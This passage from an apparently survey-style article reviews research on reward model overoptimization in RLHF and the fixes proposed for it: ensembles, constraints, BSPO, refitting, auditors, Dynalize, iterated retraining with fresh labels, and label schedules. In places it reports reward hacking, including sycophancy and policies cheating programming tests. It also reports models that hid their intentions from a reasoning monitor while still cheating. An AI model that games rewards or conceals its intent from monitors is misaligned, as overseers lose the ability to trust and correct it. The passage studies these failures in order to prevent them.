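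According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Coste and colleagues' ensembles substantially reduced overoptimization in both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. But if all four models had given the first response a 4, neither rule would have lowered its reward, however bad it was. The models could plausibly agree on a wrong score because they usually learn from the same comparisons and can share errors.

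This limit appeared in later tests. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used both rules with four reward models, but the gold score still fell as training continued. They suggest that the models made the same errors on unfamiliar responses, and that the policy produced more of these responses as it changed. Beigi and colleagues averaged the scores of an ensemble without penalizing disagreement. Sycophancy fell to 49.8%, slightly lower than with a KL penalty, but helpfulness also fell, to 66.9.

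### Holding the score at a threshold

Constrained optimization limits the reward itself. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024), Moskovitz and colleagues run experiments to find the proxy score beyond which a higher score stops being useful. They then adjust the weight on the reward during training to keep the policy's average score from passing that point.

In the theory section's example, the true reward peaks at $a = 2$, where the learned reward is 5. Holding the average learned reward at 5 would keep the policy at its best. But finding this threshold requires some measure of the true reward, and a threshold from one experiment may not work for another reward model or set of tasks.

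A policy can also change while its proxy score stays the same. When Dai and colleagues tested the method, it held the proxy score near the threshold, but the gold score kept changing. They also found that the adjustable weight made training less stable.

### Keeping to supported responses

Dai and colleagues proposed behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), which penalizes the policy for writing a token that the responses in the reward model's training data would almost never contain at that point in the text. BSPO does not penalize other tokens, so the policy can move far from the starting model as long as it avoids such tokens.

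To apply the rule, they train the reward model to predict the next token of its training responses as well as to score them. The model assigns the next token $a$ a probability $b(a \mid s)$, where $s$ is the text so far. A token is supported if this probability exceeds a tiny threshold $\varepsilon$.

PPO relies on estimates of a token's value, meaning the reward the policy can expect if it writes that token and then continues as usual. BSPO calculates the value $Q$ as follows:

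$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } b(a \mid s) > \varepsilon \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The upper line is the ordinary calculation, which adds any immediate reward $r$ to the expected value of the next token $a'$, given the extended text $s'$. The factor $\gamma$ determines how much later rewards count. The lower line assigns the lowest possible value to every unsupported token, so training steers the policy away from those tokens regardless of how the reward model scores the finished response.

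Dai and colleagues tested BSPO with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, which labeled 30,000 pairs. They trained proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters on those labels and optimized a 7-billion-parameter policy against each. With BSPO, the gold score kept rising with all three proxy sizes and finished higher than with a KL penalty, constrained optimization or either ensemble rule. BSPO also avoided overoptimization at KL divergences where a KL penalty had already failed to prevent it.

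They checked whether support separates reliable scores from unreliable ones. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses, about as often as on its test set, but on only 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones. Guessing would achieve 50%. The comparison may be confounded because unsupported responses became more common as training went on and may have differed from supported ones in other ways.

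Dai and colleagues also prove that, in theory, each update raises the policy's score from the reward model until it reaches the highest score possible using only supported tokens. This guarantees better responses only if the reward model scores supported responses accurately, and the 75.91% figure shows that it still makes errors on them.

The choice of threshold also matters. In the theory section's example, 33,000 comparisons contain 66,000 responses, and about two would lie beyond $a = 3$, where the policy has already lost everything it gained. A rule that counted two examples as support would let the policy go there. Dai and colleagues add that a new prompt may have no supported responses, so the method offers little help when the tasks change.

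### Refitting the reward model to old comparisons

Restraining optimization doesn't correct the reward model's errors. Ackermann and colleagues try to reduce these errors with importance weighting (derived in the theory section). They refit the reward model to the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs of responses that the current policy is likely to produce.

They tested the method on summaries of online posts and on short chat answers, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the comparisons and judge the results. Refitting the reward model after every policy update would take too much compute, so they refitted it after every 100,000 training samples. At each refit they also reset the KL penalty to measure distance from the current policy instead of the starting model, reasoning that the new reward model is most accurate near the current policy.

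The table shows how often, in percent, the gold model preferred each policy's answer to the dataset's reference answer. Weighted DPO, an earlier method, applies weights to the DPO loss. The row for machine labels shows another earlier method, which samples new responses, labels them automatically and refits the reward model to those labels.

| Training | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Chat, Pythia 1B | Chat, Qwen 1.5B |
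|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 17.8 | 31.6 | 28.1 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 39.3 |
| DPO | 43.7 | 76.1 | 64.8 | 70.3 | 12.4 | 67.6 |
| Weighted DPO | 47.0 | 77.1 | 64.5 | 71.5 | 10.9 | 64.5 |
| Frozen reward model | 62.9 | 80.5 | 47.3 | 64.9 | 21.3 | 66.1 |
| Refit to machine labels | 57.1 | 72.8 | – | – | 23.6 | 60.8 |
| One weighted refit | 71.4 | 87.7 | 63.4 | 78.6 | 25.3 | 68.5 |
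| Two weighted refits | 73.6 | 89.6 | 75.4 | 79.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |

Two weighted refits beat a frozen reward model in every comparison, by 9 to 28 points for summaries but only about 3 points for chat. The researchers used three random seeds only for summaries with Pythia 1B, so the small chat differences could be due to chance. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeler and judge for summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% with a frozen reward model to 70.4% with two refits.

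In three of four comparisons, refitting the reward model to machine labels did worse than leaving it frozen, perhaps because those labels repeated the old reward model's mistakes. But Ackermann and colleagues had to reconstruct this method from its published description, so they may not have reproduced it perfectly.

It's less clear that importance weighting caused the gains. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, ordinary training had a win rate of 59.6%. Resetting the KL penalty's reference point while keeping the original reward model raised it to 67.5%, and the full method with two refits reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came without changing the reward model. Weakening the KL penalty throughout training also helped, but less than the full method.

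The weights were also nearly equal, because Ackermann and colleagues flattened them with an exponent of 0.001. That exponent gave a win rate of 74.3%. Exponents of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, which make the weights less equal, gave 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, so stronger weighting had no consistent benefit. The ablation did not include a policy trained on a reward model refitted without weights, so it does not separate the effect of weighting from that of refitting.

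Refitting after every 25,000 or 50,000 samples gave a lower final gold score than refitting after every 100,000, even though the theory favors refitting after every update. Each refit resets the network that estimates values for PPO, and Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the policy received poor training signals until that network recovered. The best interval may therefore depend on the training procedure.

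### A reward model that follows a video generator

Some systems move away from their reward model's training data much faster than language models do. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a video generator that turns random noise into video step by step. To save computation, its reward model scores the unfinished video in compressed form, without converting it to frames. When training lacked a term to keep the generator close to real footage, the videos began to blur after about 15 updates and collapsed by update 100, while the reward stayed high.

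That term slowed the failure but did not prevent it. Over 1,000 updates, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74. Image quality on the automatic benchmark VBench fell from 67.9 to 64.2, and the measure of movement fell from 68.1 to 27.8.

Before each generator update, CORE trains the scoring part of the reward model for ten steps on the generator's latest output. The reward model learns to score preferred real videos above generated ones and above real videos that an existing dataset marks as worse. The second comparison keeps human preferences in the training data. Without it, the reward model could learn to detect harmless signs that a video is artificial and reward realism instead of quality.

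No person judges the new videos. The method assumes that a preferred real video is better than a generated one, an assumption that becomes less reliable as the generator improves. For text, expert demonstrations are a rough equivalent, but only for tasks where good ones exist.

Updating the reward model was not enough by itself. Early versions trained the generator toward a fixed high score that it never reached, so the reward kept pushing it at every step. The movement measure rose to between 84 and 90, then fell to between 17 and 19. The videos became nearly static, which raised their scores for frame-to-frame consistency.

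Su and colleagues therefore changed the generator's goal, which in CORE is only to match the score of a real video made for the same prompt. Once the scores match, the reward stops changing the generator. Another term keeps the generated video's internal features close to those of the real one. The finished system scored 86.7 for movement, and its average over six quality measures rose from 81.4 to 84.1, although image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.4.

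CORE's stability thus depends on weaker optimization and constant comparison with real videos, as well as on updating the reward model. CORE is also limited in what it can achieve, because it does not reward the generator for exceeding the quality of its examples.

### Corrections from other models

Another way to repair the reward is to leave the reward model frozen and have a second model correct its scores. Beigi and colleagues train one model to find responses that the reward model overrates and an auditor to recognize them from the reward model's internal activity. During ordinary training, the auditor reduces the reward for suspicious responses.

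With an auditor, Llama-3.1-8B's sycophancy rate was 36.4%, close to its rate before reinforcement learning, and its helpfulness was 78.6, almost as high as with no safeguard. On programming tasks, the share of responses that cheated the tests fell from 56.9% to 18.4%. An auditor trained on one of these problems also helped with others. But Beigi and colleagues used outside measures of quality to check the auditor's good training examples. The auditor also stays frozen while the policy trains, so it could become outdated too.

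Dynalize, the method that Baldo and colleagues propose, keeps looking for new problems during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses with their scores. It looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to encourage and describes them as penalties, at most one of which takes effect each time. A smaller model then checks every response against the list. The reward becomes

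$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j} h_j(x,y)$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if response $y$ shows pattern $j$ and 0 otherwise. Baldo and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so a response with three of the patterns loses 1.5 points. A penalty leaves the list once no sampled response triggers it.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
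| Counseling, with Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Dynalize's final scores were higher than the best scores without it, so even perfect early stopping would not have done as well. The large model that proposed the penalties also judged the main counseling benchmark, so its judgments could have favored Dynalize. When a different model, Kimi-K3, judged the same policies, the final scores were 4.06 with Dynalize and 3.54 without it, so the advantage does not depend on a single judge.

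Many of the patterns were harmless in any one response. Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly all the stories came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A rule like BSPO's would probably not prevent this, because it does not limit how often the policy uses a supported word, and "Okay" counts as supported if labelers saw even a few replies that began with it.

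The model's reasoning also became more repetitive, though the reward model never scored it. The share of reasoning traces that named the website the story prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

Dynalize can act only after a pattern appears in the sampled responses. It also relies on the proposing model to identify undesirable patterns, so it replaces human judgment with another model's. Checking every response makes training more expensive.

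A policy might also learn to hide a problem from the model that checks for it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes coding experiments in which training began to penalize models for what a monitor found in their written reasoning. The models then stopped revealing their intentions but kept cheating. Dynalize's judge checks responses, not reasoning, but penalizing a pattern could still favor subtler versions of it.

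### Retraining on the discovered exploits

Developers could retrain the reward model using the list of its weaknesses that Dynalize produces. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counseling. They paired responses that triggered no penalties with responses to the same prompts that triggered at least one, and labeled the penalty-free responses as preferred. This produced about 15,000 new pairs, which they added to the original 30,000 or so.

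The retrained reward model's test accuracy was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original. This small difference did not indicate whether the new model would be harder to exploit. When a new policy was trained against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Dynalize found mostly different patterns in this policy. Retraining had probably corrected some of the old weaknesses, but the policy exploited others. Adding Dynalize's penalties to the retrained reward model again gave better results than the model alone.

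Beigi and colleagues had more success with a similar repair. They retrained a reward model on the overrated responses that their first model had found, and sycophancy fell from 67.6% to 43.1%. But they measured the kind of behavior the new data targeted, while Baldo and colleagues measured overall quality. The two results are compatible if retraining fixes only known weaknesses.

The counseling experiment tested only one round of retraining, with labels from a model. The preferred responses also had to score in the top quarter according to the original reward model, so the new pairs could pass on any of its errors that the penalties did not cover. The experiment doesn't show that repeated retraining would fail, or that new human comparisons of the same responses would help as little.

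### Can the policy and its evaluator fail together?

A reward model that changes with the policy can stay accurate on new responses, but it can also pick up the policy's errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that if the two adapt closely to each other without outside grounding, they can settle on shared shortcuts instead of the intended goal. For example, if one model both writes answers and grades them, nothing in the loop corrects a bias in its grades.

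The survey supports this warning with an experiment from *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trains a single model as both policy and evaluator. The model trains partly on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. It also ranks responses from existing preference datasets and gets a higher reward when its ranking is closer to the recorded one. For open-ended requests, it writes eight responses and scores them itself, and those scores are used as rewards.

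Lu and colleagues also trained a version without the preference data. They tested each version as an evaluator on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers.

| Training data for Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2 |
| Reasoning problems and open-ended requests | 62.4 |
| Preference data and open-ended requests | 84.7 |
| Preference data and reasoning problems | 85.2 |

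The version without preference data was a poor evaluator, which supports the survey's claim that a model's own scores may not be enough to make it a good judge. It was still slightly better than the base model overall, although its score on safety comparisons fell from 65.8 to 61.4. Lu and colleagues did not report how well this version answered requests, so the experiment can't show that the policy and evaluator learned the same shortcuts.

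In the main experiment, training the policy and evaluator together worked better than keeping the evaluator frozen. With all three kinds of data, the jointly trained model scored 44.8 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval and averaged 35.7 on mathematics. The same base model trained against a separate, frozen evaluator scored 42.2 and 32.7. The preference data was fixed, so old labels can help keep an evaluator useful while the policy changes, though the experiment doesn't show for how long.

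The early versions of CORE are better evidence for the survey's warning, because the videos became nearly static even though the reward model kept training on the generator's new output. They also suggest that old human labels are not always enough grounding, since the reward model was training on existing preference pairs throughout. But the failure depended on how strongly the generator was optimized for the reward, and Su and colleagues prevented it without collecting new labels.

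The survey suggests training the evaluator adversarially to resist the policy's latest exploits. This could stop the two from agreeing too easily, but the evaluator still needs some way to recognize an exploit. If that comes from the old comparisons or from another model, any mistake the evaluator shares with that source can go uncorrected.

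## Experiments on retraining with fresh labels

New human comparisons of the policy's current responses can correct errors that the old comparisons never covered. The Atari experiments suggested that this works, since persistent reward hacking appeared only after the researchers froze the feedback. Experiments with language models mostly support this, though the size of the benefit varies. They also show that fresh labels can repeat the judges' mistakes.

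### Early tests with human labelers

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on two kinds of tasks. In the style tasks, the model continued a book passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way. In the summarization tasks, it summarized news articles or Reddit posts. Labelers picked the best of four responses to each prompt.

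In the offline version, the reward model learned only from judgments of the starting model's responses. In the online version, people kept judging the current policy's responses while it trained. The researchers fitted the reward model before policy training and refitted it 19 times as labels arrived, each time using every label collected so far. They collected labels faster at first, aiming to have three-quarters of the new ones by the halfway point.

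For summaries, each version used 60,000 labels. Ziegler and colleagues report in their introduction that labelers preferred the online policy's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time, but their detailed results give 64%, and 65% for news articles. The 64% and 65% figures come from a test on 1,024 articles per dataset, with three people judging each one. For the style tasks, each version used 5,000 labels and the two were about equal, with the online policy winning 50% of comparisons for cheerfulness and 52% for descriptiveness.

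One likely reason for the difference is that style is easier to learn. Policies trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 style labels performed similarly, and earlier work had found that language models can learn to recognize sentiment from very few examples. The researchers also kept the style policies within about 10 nats of the starting model, so the reward model didn't have to score very unfamiliar text.

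Summarization required a larger change in behavior. The researchers checked 30 of the starting model's summaries from each dataset and found only 6 accurate in each. After online training, 26 of 30 were accurate for Reddit and 29 of 30 for news. Labels on the starting model's responses therefore covered few accurate summaries, which may explain why the offline policy often got facts wrong.

The size of the online advantage is uncertain because results varied between training runs. On Reddit posts, a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time, ten points below even. Extra labels should not make a summarizer worse, so chance could plausibly shift a win rate by that much. The online advantage was only 14 or 15 points. Ziegler and colleagues warn that a similar gap on an automatic measure of summary quality may be largely noise.

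Fresh labels also reinforced the online policies' habit of copying whole sentences from the source, which the researchers did not want but which accounted for most of the policies' accuracy. Labelers preferred the policies' summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. Continuous collection made this hard to correct, because a careless labeler's choices could affect the reward model before anyone noticed. The researchers concluded that it would be better to collect labels in batches and freeze the reward model between them.

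### Static data against data from successive policies

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected fresh labels in batches, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked with the models and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. About once a week, the researchers added comparisons of the latest policies' responses to the existing data and trained new reward models and policies.

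Elo scores calculated from crowdworkers' choices measured the quality of the models. A 100-point lead means people prefer a model 64% of the time. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained with the new data to those trained on static data, which came from the starting model and from best-of-n sampling. But the new policies were also trained with about 20% more data and better settings.

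The researchers therefore compared two 52-billion-parameter policies with the same settings and equal amounts of data, so more data could not explain a difference between them. One used about 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses. The other used about 15,000 of these, 15,000 comparisons from best-of-n sampling and 15,000 from earlier RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The researchers plotted Elo scores for successive snapshots of both runs instead of giving a single margin.

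Other explanations are possible. The group of crowdworkers changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues expect that its quality improved, so the later labels may have been better. The two policies also trained on partly different prompts. And because a third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling, the benefit may have come from labeling better responses in general, not from labeling an RLHF policy's responses in particular.

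Comparisons between better responses are valuable because the reward model ranks these responses less accurately. The final reward model correctly ranked 74% of test pairs from the starting model, 70% of those from best-of-n sampling and 67% of those from the RLHF policies. A dataset from the starting model alone contains few pairs in which both responses are very good, but those are the pairs needed to improve a well-trained policy.

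The reward model's scores remained unreliable even with weekly labels. During training, they predicted much higher Elo gains than crowdworkers' choices showed. Part of the gap arose because the reward model scored single responses added to existing conversations, while crowdworkers had whole conversations with the policy. When the researchers scored the crowdworkers' conversations instead, much of the gap disappeared.

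Some of the remaining gap may come from assuming that score differences add up. If one snapshot scores two points above a second on the reward model's scale, and the second scores two points above a third, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will choose the first over the third 98% of the time. The true figure could be lower even if both two-point gaps are right. The reward model may also have overrated some responses.

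New labels also have to come from asking crowdworkers the right question. For harmlessness, the researchers had asked them to choose the more harmful response, to explore the models' worst behavior. The resulting data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. At one stage, many policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. More comparisons of the same kind would have taught the reward model more about what to avoid, but little about what a good reply looks like.

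### Four rounds with a simulated judge

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared many versions of iterated RLHF, judged by a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for testing this kind of training.

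Each round had the same steps:

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picks the better one.
2. The researchers choose which comparisons to use from this and earlier rounds, and train a new reward model on them. It always starts from the same initial model.
3. They use the new reward model alone or combine it with earlier ones.
4. They choose a starting point for the policy and train it against the resulting reward for 6,000 steps of PPO. The KL penalty is very weak, with a coefficient of 0.0001.

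They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every version with eight random seeds. The table compares the options.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Newest batch, a fixed-size sample from all batches, or all batches pooled | Pooling was best |
| Reward models | Newest alone, average score, lowest score, or averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, the average and lowest scores came close to pooling the data |
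| Policy's starting point | Supervised model, previous policy, or a point between earlier weights | Restarting from the supervised model was most reliable |

The best version pooled all the data, used only the newest reward model, and restarted from the supervised model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, and the proxy and gold scores were much closer together. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

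The version that used only the newest batch gives the clearest evidence that fresh responses matter. Its fourth reward model was trained on only 1,000 comparisons, as many as the first, but the policy trained against it avoided the first round's collapse. The pooled reward model did better still, but by then it had 4,000 comparisons. Wolf and colleagues did not test a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses, so it is unclear how much of the pooled version's gain came from fresh responses rather than extra labels.

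The first round may also have been unusually easy to improve on. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A developer who starts with tens of thousands of comparisons might gain less from another round.

### Why overoptimized policies are hard to recover

A policy that starts each round where the last one ended keeps the flaws it learned as well as the progress it made. In these experiments, such policies overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that used the same sampling of old data but restarted from the supervised model improved every round.

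Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety during long training. If a policy almost always writes the same answer to a prompt, two samples give the judge little to compare. A better reward model may then have little effect, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy still produces.

They also tried a compromise that moves the starting weights only part of the way toward the last trained policy:

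$$\pi_k^{\mathrm{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\pi_{k-1}^{\mathrm{init}} + \eta\,\pi_{k-1}$$

Here $\pi_{k-1}^{\mathrm{init}}$ is the policy's weights at the start of the previous round, and $\pi_{k-1}$ is its weights at the end. With $\eta$ at 1, the policy continues from $\pi_{k-1}$. Intermediate values of $\eta$ gave steady improvement on average and worked better with the larger reward model, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover.

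A restarted policy has to relearn everything useful from earlier rounds. Restarting also makes old comparisons more valuable. The policy's responses resemble the supervised model's at first and change gradually, so the reward model has to be accurate throughout training. A reward model trained only on the newest responses might give poor guidance at the beginning.

Ackermann and colleagues continued training their policies after each refit of the reward model and still improved them, so continuing is not always a mistake. However, they refitted during a single training run, while the rounds here were long enough for a policy to overoptimize badly before the next labels arrived. A developer who continues from an earlier policy should therefore choose a checkpoint from before its quality fell.

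### What average scores can hide

Proxy and gold rewards can have the same average even when different responses score highest on each. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions of the two rewards on 2,000 instructions they had not used for training.

They first rescaled both sets of scores to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. This removes differences in units, which do not affect how a reward ranks policies. They then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

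$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g,g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,g)]$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are two proxy scores drawn at random, and $g$ and $g'$ are two gold scores. The function $k$ measures how close two scores are. It equals 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. If the distributions match, scores are as close across the two sets as within each set, and the result is zero.

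Suppose the gold model gives half of all responses a score of 1 and the other half −1, while the proxy gives one response in ten a 3 and the rest −1/3. Both sets of scores have mean 0 and variance 1, but their squared MMD is 0.28 with the kernel $k(u,v) = e^{-(u-v)^2/2}$. A policy trained against this proxy would learn to produce the responses that the proxy scores 3, although the gold model scores no response above 1.

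The MMD fell at first as the policy's responses became more like those in the reward model's training data. It then rose again at high KL divergence in every round, and fastest in the first. The reward model therefore still became less accurate as the policy moved, even in later rounds when the average scores looked much better.

A low MMD does not guarantee a good policy. Training the reward model on only the newest batch gave a consistently low MMD in the final round, but pooling all the data gave higher gold scores.

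### Why repeated rounds may not settle

Ideally, retraining would eventually stop changing the reward model. The policy would optimize the reward model, people would label the new responses, and refitting would produce the same reward model. Research on performative prediction, which studies models that affect the data they later receive, calls such a model performatively stable. Repeated retraining reliably converges to one if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Wolf and colleagues note that RLHF generally does not meet this condition, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy.

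In the theory section's example, the true reward is $4a - a^2$, which is highest at $a = 2$, and the reward model can learn only a straight line. Suppose developers now collect unlimited, error-free labels on the current policy's responses before every round, then continue training from that policy and measure the KL penalty from it. If the policy's mean is $m$, the new line has a slope of $4 - 2m$, and the next round moves the mean by that slope times $0.25/\beta$.

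| $\beta$ | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

With a strong enough penalty $\beta$, fresh labels lead the policy to the best point even though the reward model is misspecified. At $\beta = 0.25$, the policy jumps back and forth across the best point forever and never does better than it did at the start. Below 0.25, the jumps grow.

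In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) studied a related failure in neural networks, which they call alignment collapse. The policy produces the responses used to retrain the reward model, so it also influences the reward model's future errors. Standard training ignores this influence. The researchers warn that a policy can exploit responses the reward model overrates, and that retraining on those responses can then reinforce the errors.

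In one test, the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space where the true reward was highest at one location. In each of 4,000 rounds, the researchers gave the reward model, a small neural network, five new examples with their true rewards. The policy first moved toward the best location but then drifted away, despite constant, accurate feedback. This drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and larger reward models often reduced it substantially.

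Their remedy changes the reward to account for retraining:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\ \mathcal{I}(x,y)\big\rangle$$

The vector $\mathcal{I}(x,y)$ describes how giving a response more weight in the training data would change the reward model's parameters, and $\bar g$ describes how changes in those parameters affect the policy's average reward. If labels would show that a response is overrated, retraining would usually lower its score, so the added term discourages the policy from writing it. But the term also rewards responses that would raise the policy's future scores, so it could encourage manipulation if those responses fooled the labelers.

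Gauthier and colleagues also tested approximations of this remedy on Llama-3.2-1B, with another copy of the model as the judge. One version used the judge's preferences to estimate the reward model's errors when selecting responses. It won 63% of decided comparisons against standard iterated RLHF, but it had extra information from the judge. A fairer version estimated the errors from how the reward model's scores had changed since its last update. It had a small advantage, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. Both methods retrained the reward model, so the test did not measure whether standard retraining was worse than leaving it frozen.

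Fresh labels can also strengthen an unwanted trait that appears mainly in good responses. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (*Alignment Tampering*, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model so that its better responses tended to contain the word "AI". The judge chose responses for their quality, but the reward model learned to reward the word as well, and reinforcement learning raised the share of responses containing it from 19% to 100%. Iterated RLHF did not solve the problem without reducing response quality.

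### Do the small experiments carry over?

Wolf and colleagues used models far smaller than today's leading systems. Overoptimization is usually milder with larger reward models, so a modern developer might have less to repair after the first round. But a more capable policy may find exploits that a 410-million-parameter model could not. The finding that gains flatten after three rounds is therefore a poor guide to how many rounds a large model needs.

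A simulated judge also makes pooling look safer than it may be in practice. The gold model applies the same standard in every round, so old and new labels are always consistent. Human labelers are much less consistent. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, and the group of crowdworkers changed over time. If people's standards change between rounds, pooling could preserve outdated preferences.

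The gold model's scores may also become unreliable when the policy has moved 200 nats, so some of the measured improvement could come from matching the gold model's errors more closely. Human judges would avoid that problem, but the copied summaries show that they can introduce others.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic also pooled old and new comparisons and trained a new policy in each round, but at a larger scale, with a 52-billion-parameter model and human judges. Their success provides some support for this approach, but it shows only that the approach can work, because they did not compare it with other ways of combining data or starting the policy. The evidence that fresh labels help is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of using them, because the benefit appeared with both human and simulated judges.

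More recently, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) trained Google's Gemma language models with a method that updates the policy and the reward model as new preference labels arrive. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. But the method also estimates the reward model's uncertainty, uses it to choose informative comparisons, and adds a small positive amount to each reward signal, so the tenfold saving reflects more than fresher labels. The researchers expect a thousandfold saving with a million labels, but this extrapolates to more than fifty times as many labels as their method needed for the tenfold result.

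## How often to collect new feedback

Fresh labels usually help, but they cost money and take time. Developers therefore need a refresh schedule, a rule for when to collect new human feedback and how much. Most of the evidence shows only that a particular schedule worked, and very little of it compares schedules that use the same number of labels.

| Schedule | Rule | Evidence for the timing |
|---|---|---|
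| Declining rate | Label throughout training, most heavily at the start | In games, it beat labeling only at the start |
| Fixed cadence | Label a new batch at regular intervals, such as every week | Developers report using it |
| Few large batches | Label a batch after each full round of policy training | Theory, practical experience and a simulation |
| Triggered refresh | Label when some measurement crosses a threshold | Mostly reasoning |

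### Labeling most heavily at the start

Christiano and colleagues called their schedule label annealing. In the Atari games, they began with 500 comparisons of an untrained policy's play. They then kept collecting labels during training, at a rate roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5 \times 10^6}{T + 5 \times 10^6}$$

where $T$ measures how long the policy has trained. Ibarz and colleagues used the same formula, with 500 initial labels and another 6,300 spread over 50 million steps. After $T$ steps, the formula calls for a share $\ln(1 + T/(5 \times 10^6))/\ln 11$ of those 6,300 labels.

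| Training steps (millions) | Labels at the declining rate | Labels at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 500 | 500 |
| 0–10 | 2,886 | 1,260 |
| 10–20 | 1,342 | 1,260 |
| 20–30 | 884 | 1,260 |
| 30–40 | 660 | 1,260 |
| 40–50 | 527 | 1,260 |

Christiano and colleagues collected half of their labels before the policy had completed a fifth of its training. They wanted the reward model to be good from the start, since an early policy might learn bad habits that it could not unlearn. They also wanted enough later labels to cover the new situations that a better policy reaches. To make sure these later labels influenced the Atari reward model, they trained it on only the latest 3,000 labels. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, they had stopped using the oldest 2,500.

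The formula supplies the same number of labels each time $T + 5$ million doubles. In the example, about 1,820 labels arrive in the first 5 million steps, the same number in the next 10 million, and the same number in the 20 million after that. This schedule is sensible if the policy changes quickly at first and slowly later, but it leaves few labels for an exploit that appears late. By the end of training, only about 48 labels arrive per million steps. If a fifth of all clips show the exploit, 36% of random pairs contain at least one such clip, so about 17 labels per million steps would involve it. A constant rate would provide about 45 labels involving the exploit per million steps.

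For summaries and style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues used a different declining rate. Before training example $n$ of $N$, they wanted this many labels:

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N_r - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of labels before policy training and $N_r$ is the final total. The labeling rate falls linearly to zero. Both formulas place about three-quarters of the new labels in the first half of training. The Atari formula places 29% in the first tenth and 4% in the last tenth, while this one places 19% and 1%.

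Human labelers don't always keep to a planned schedule. Ziegler and colleagues paused training whenever the labels fell behind. Christiano and colleagues let training continue, and their contractors worked at uneven rates. On most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. The researchers suggest that bursts of labeling may have covered only a narrow part of the game, though contractors' mistakes and disagreements could also explain the difference.

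Collecting labels at a declining rate clearly did better than collecting them all at the start. However, neither Atari study compared the declining rate with a constant one, so the experiments are stronger evidence for continuing to collect labels than for any particular schedule.

### How many labels a run needs

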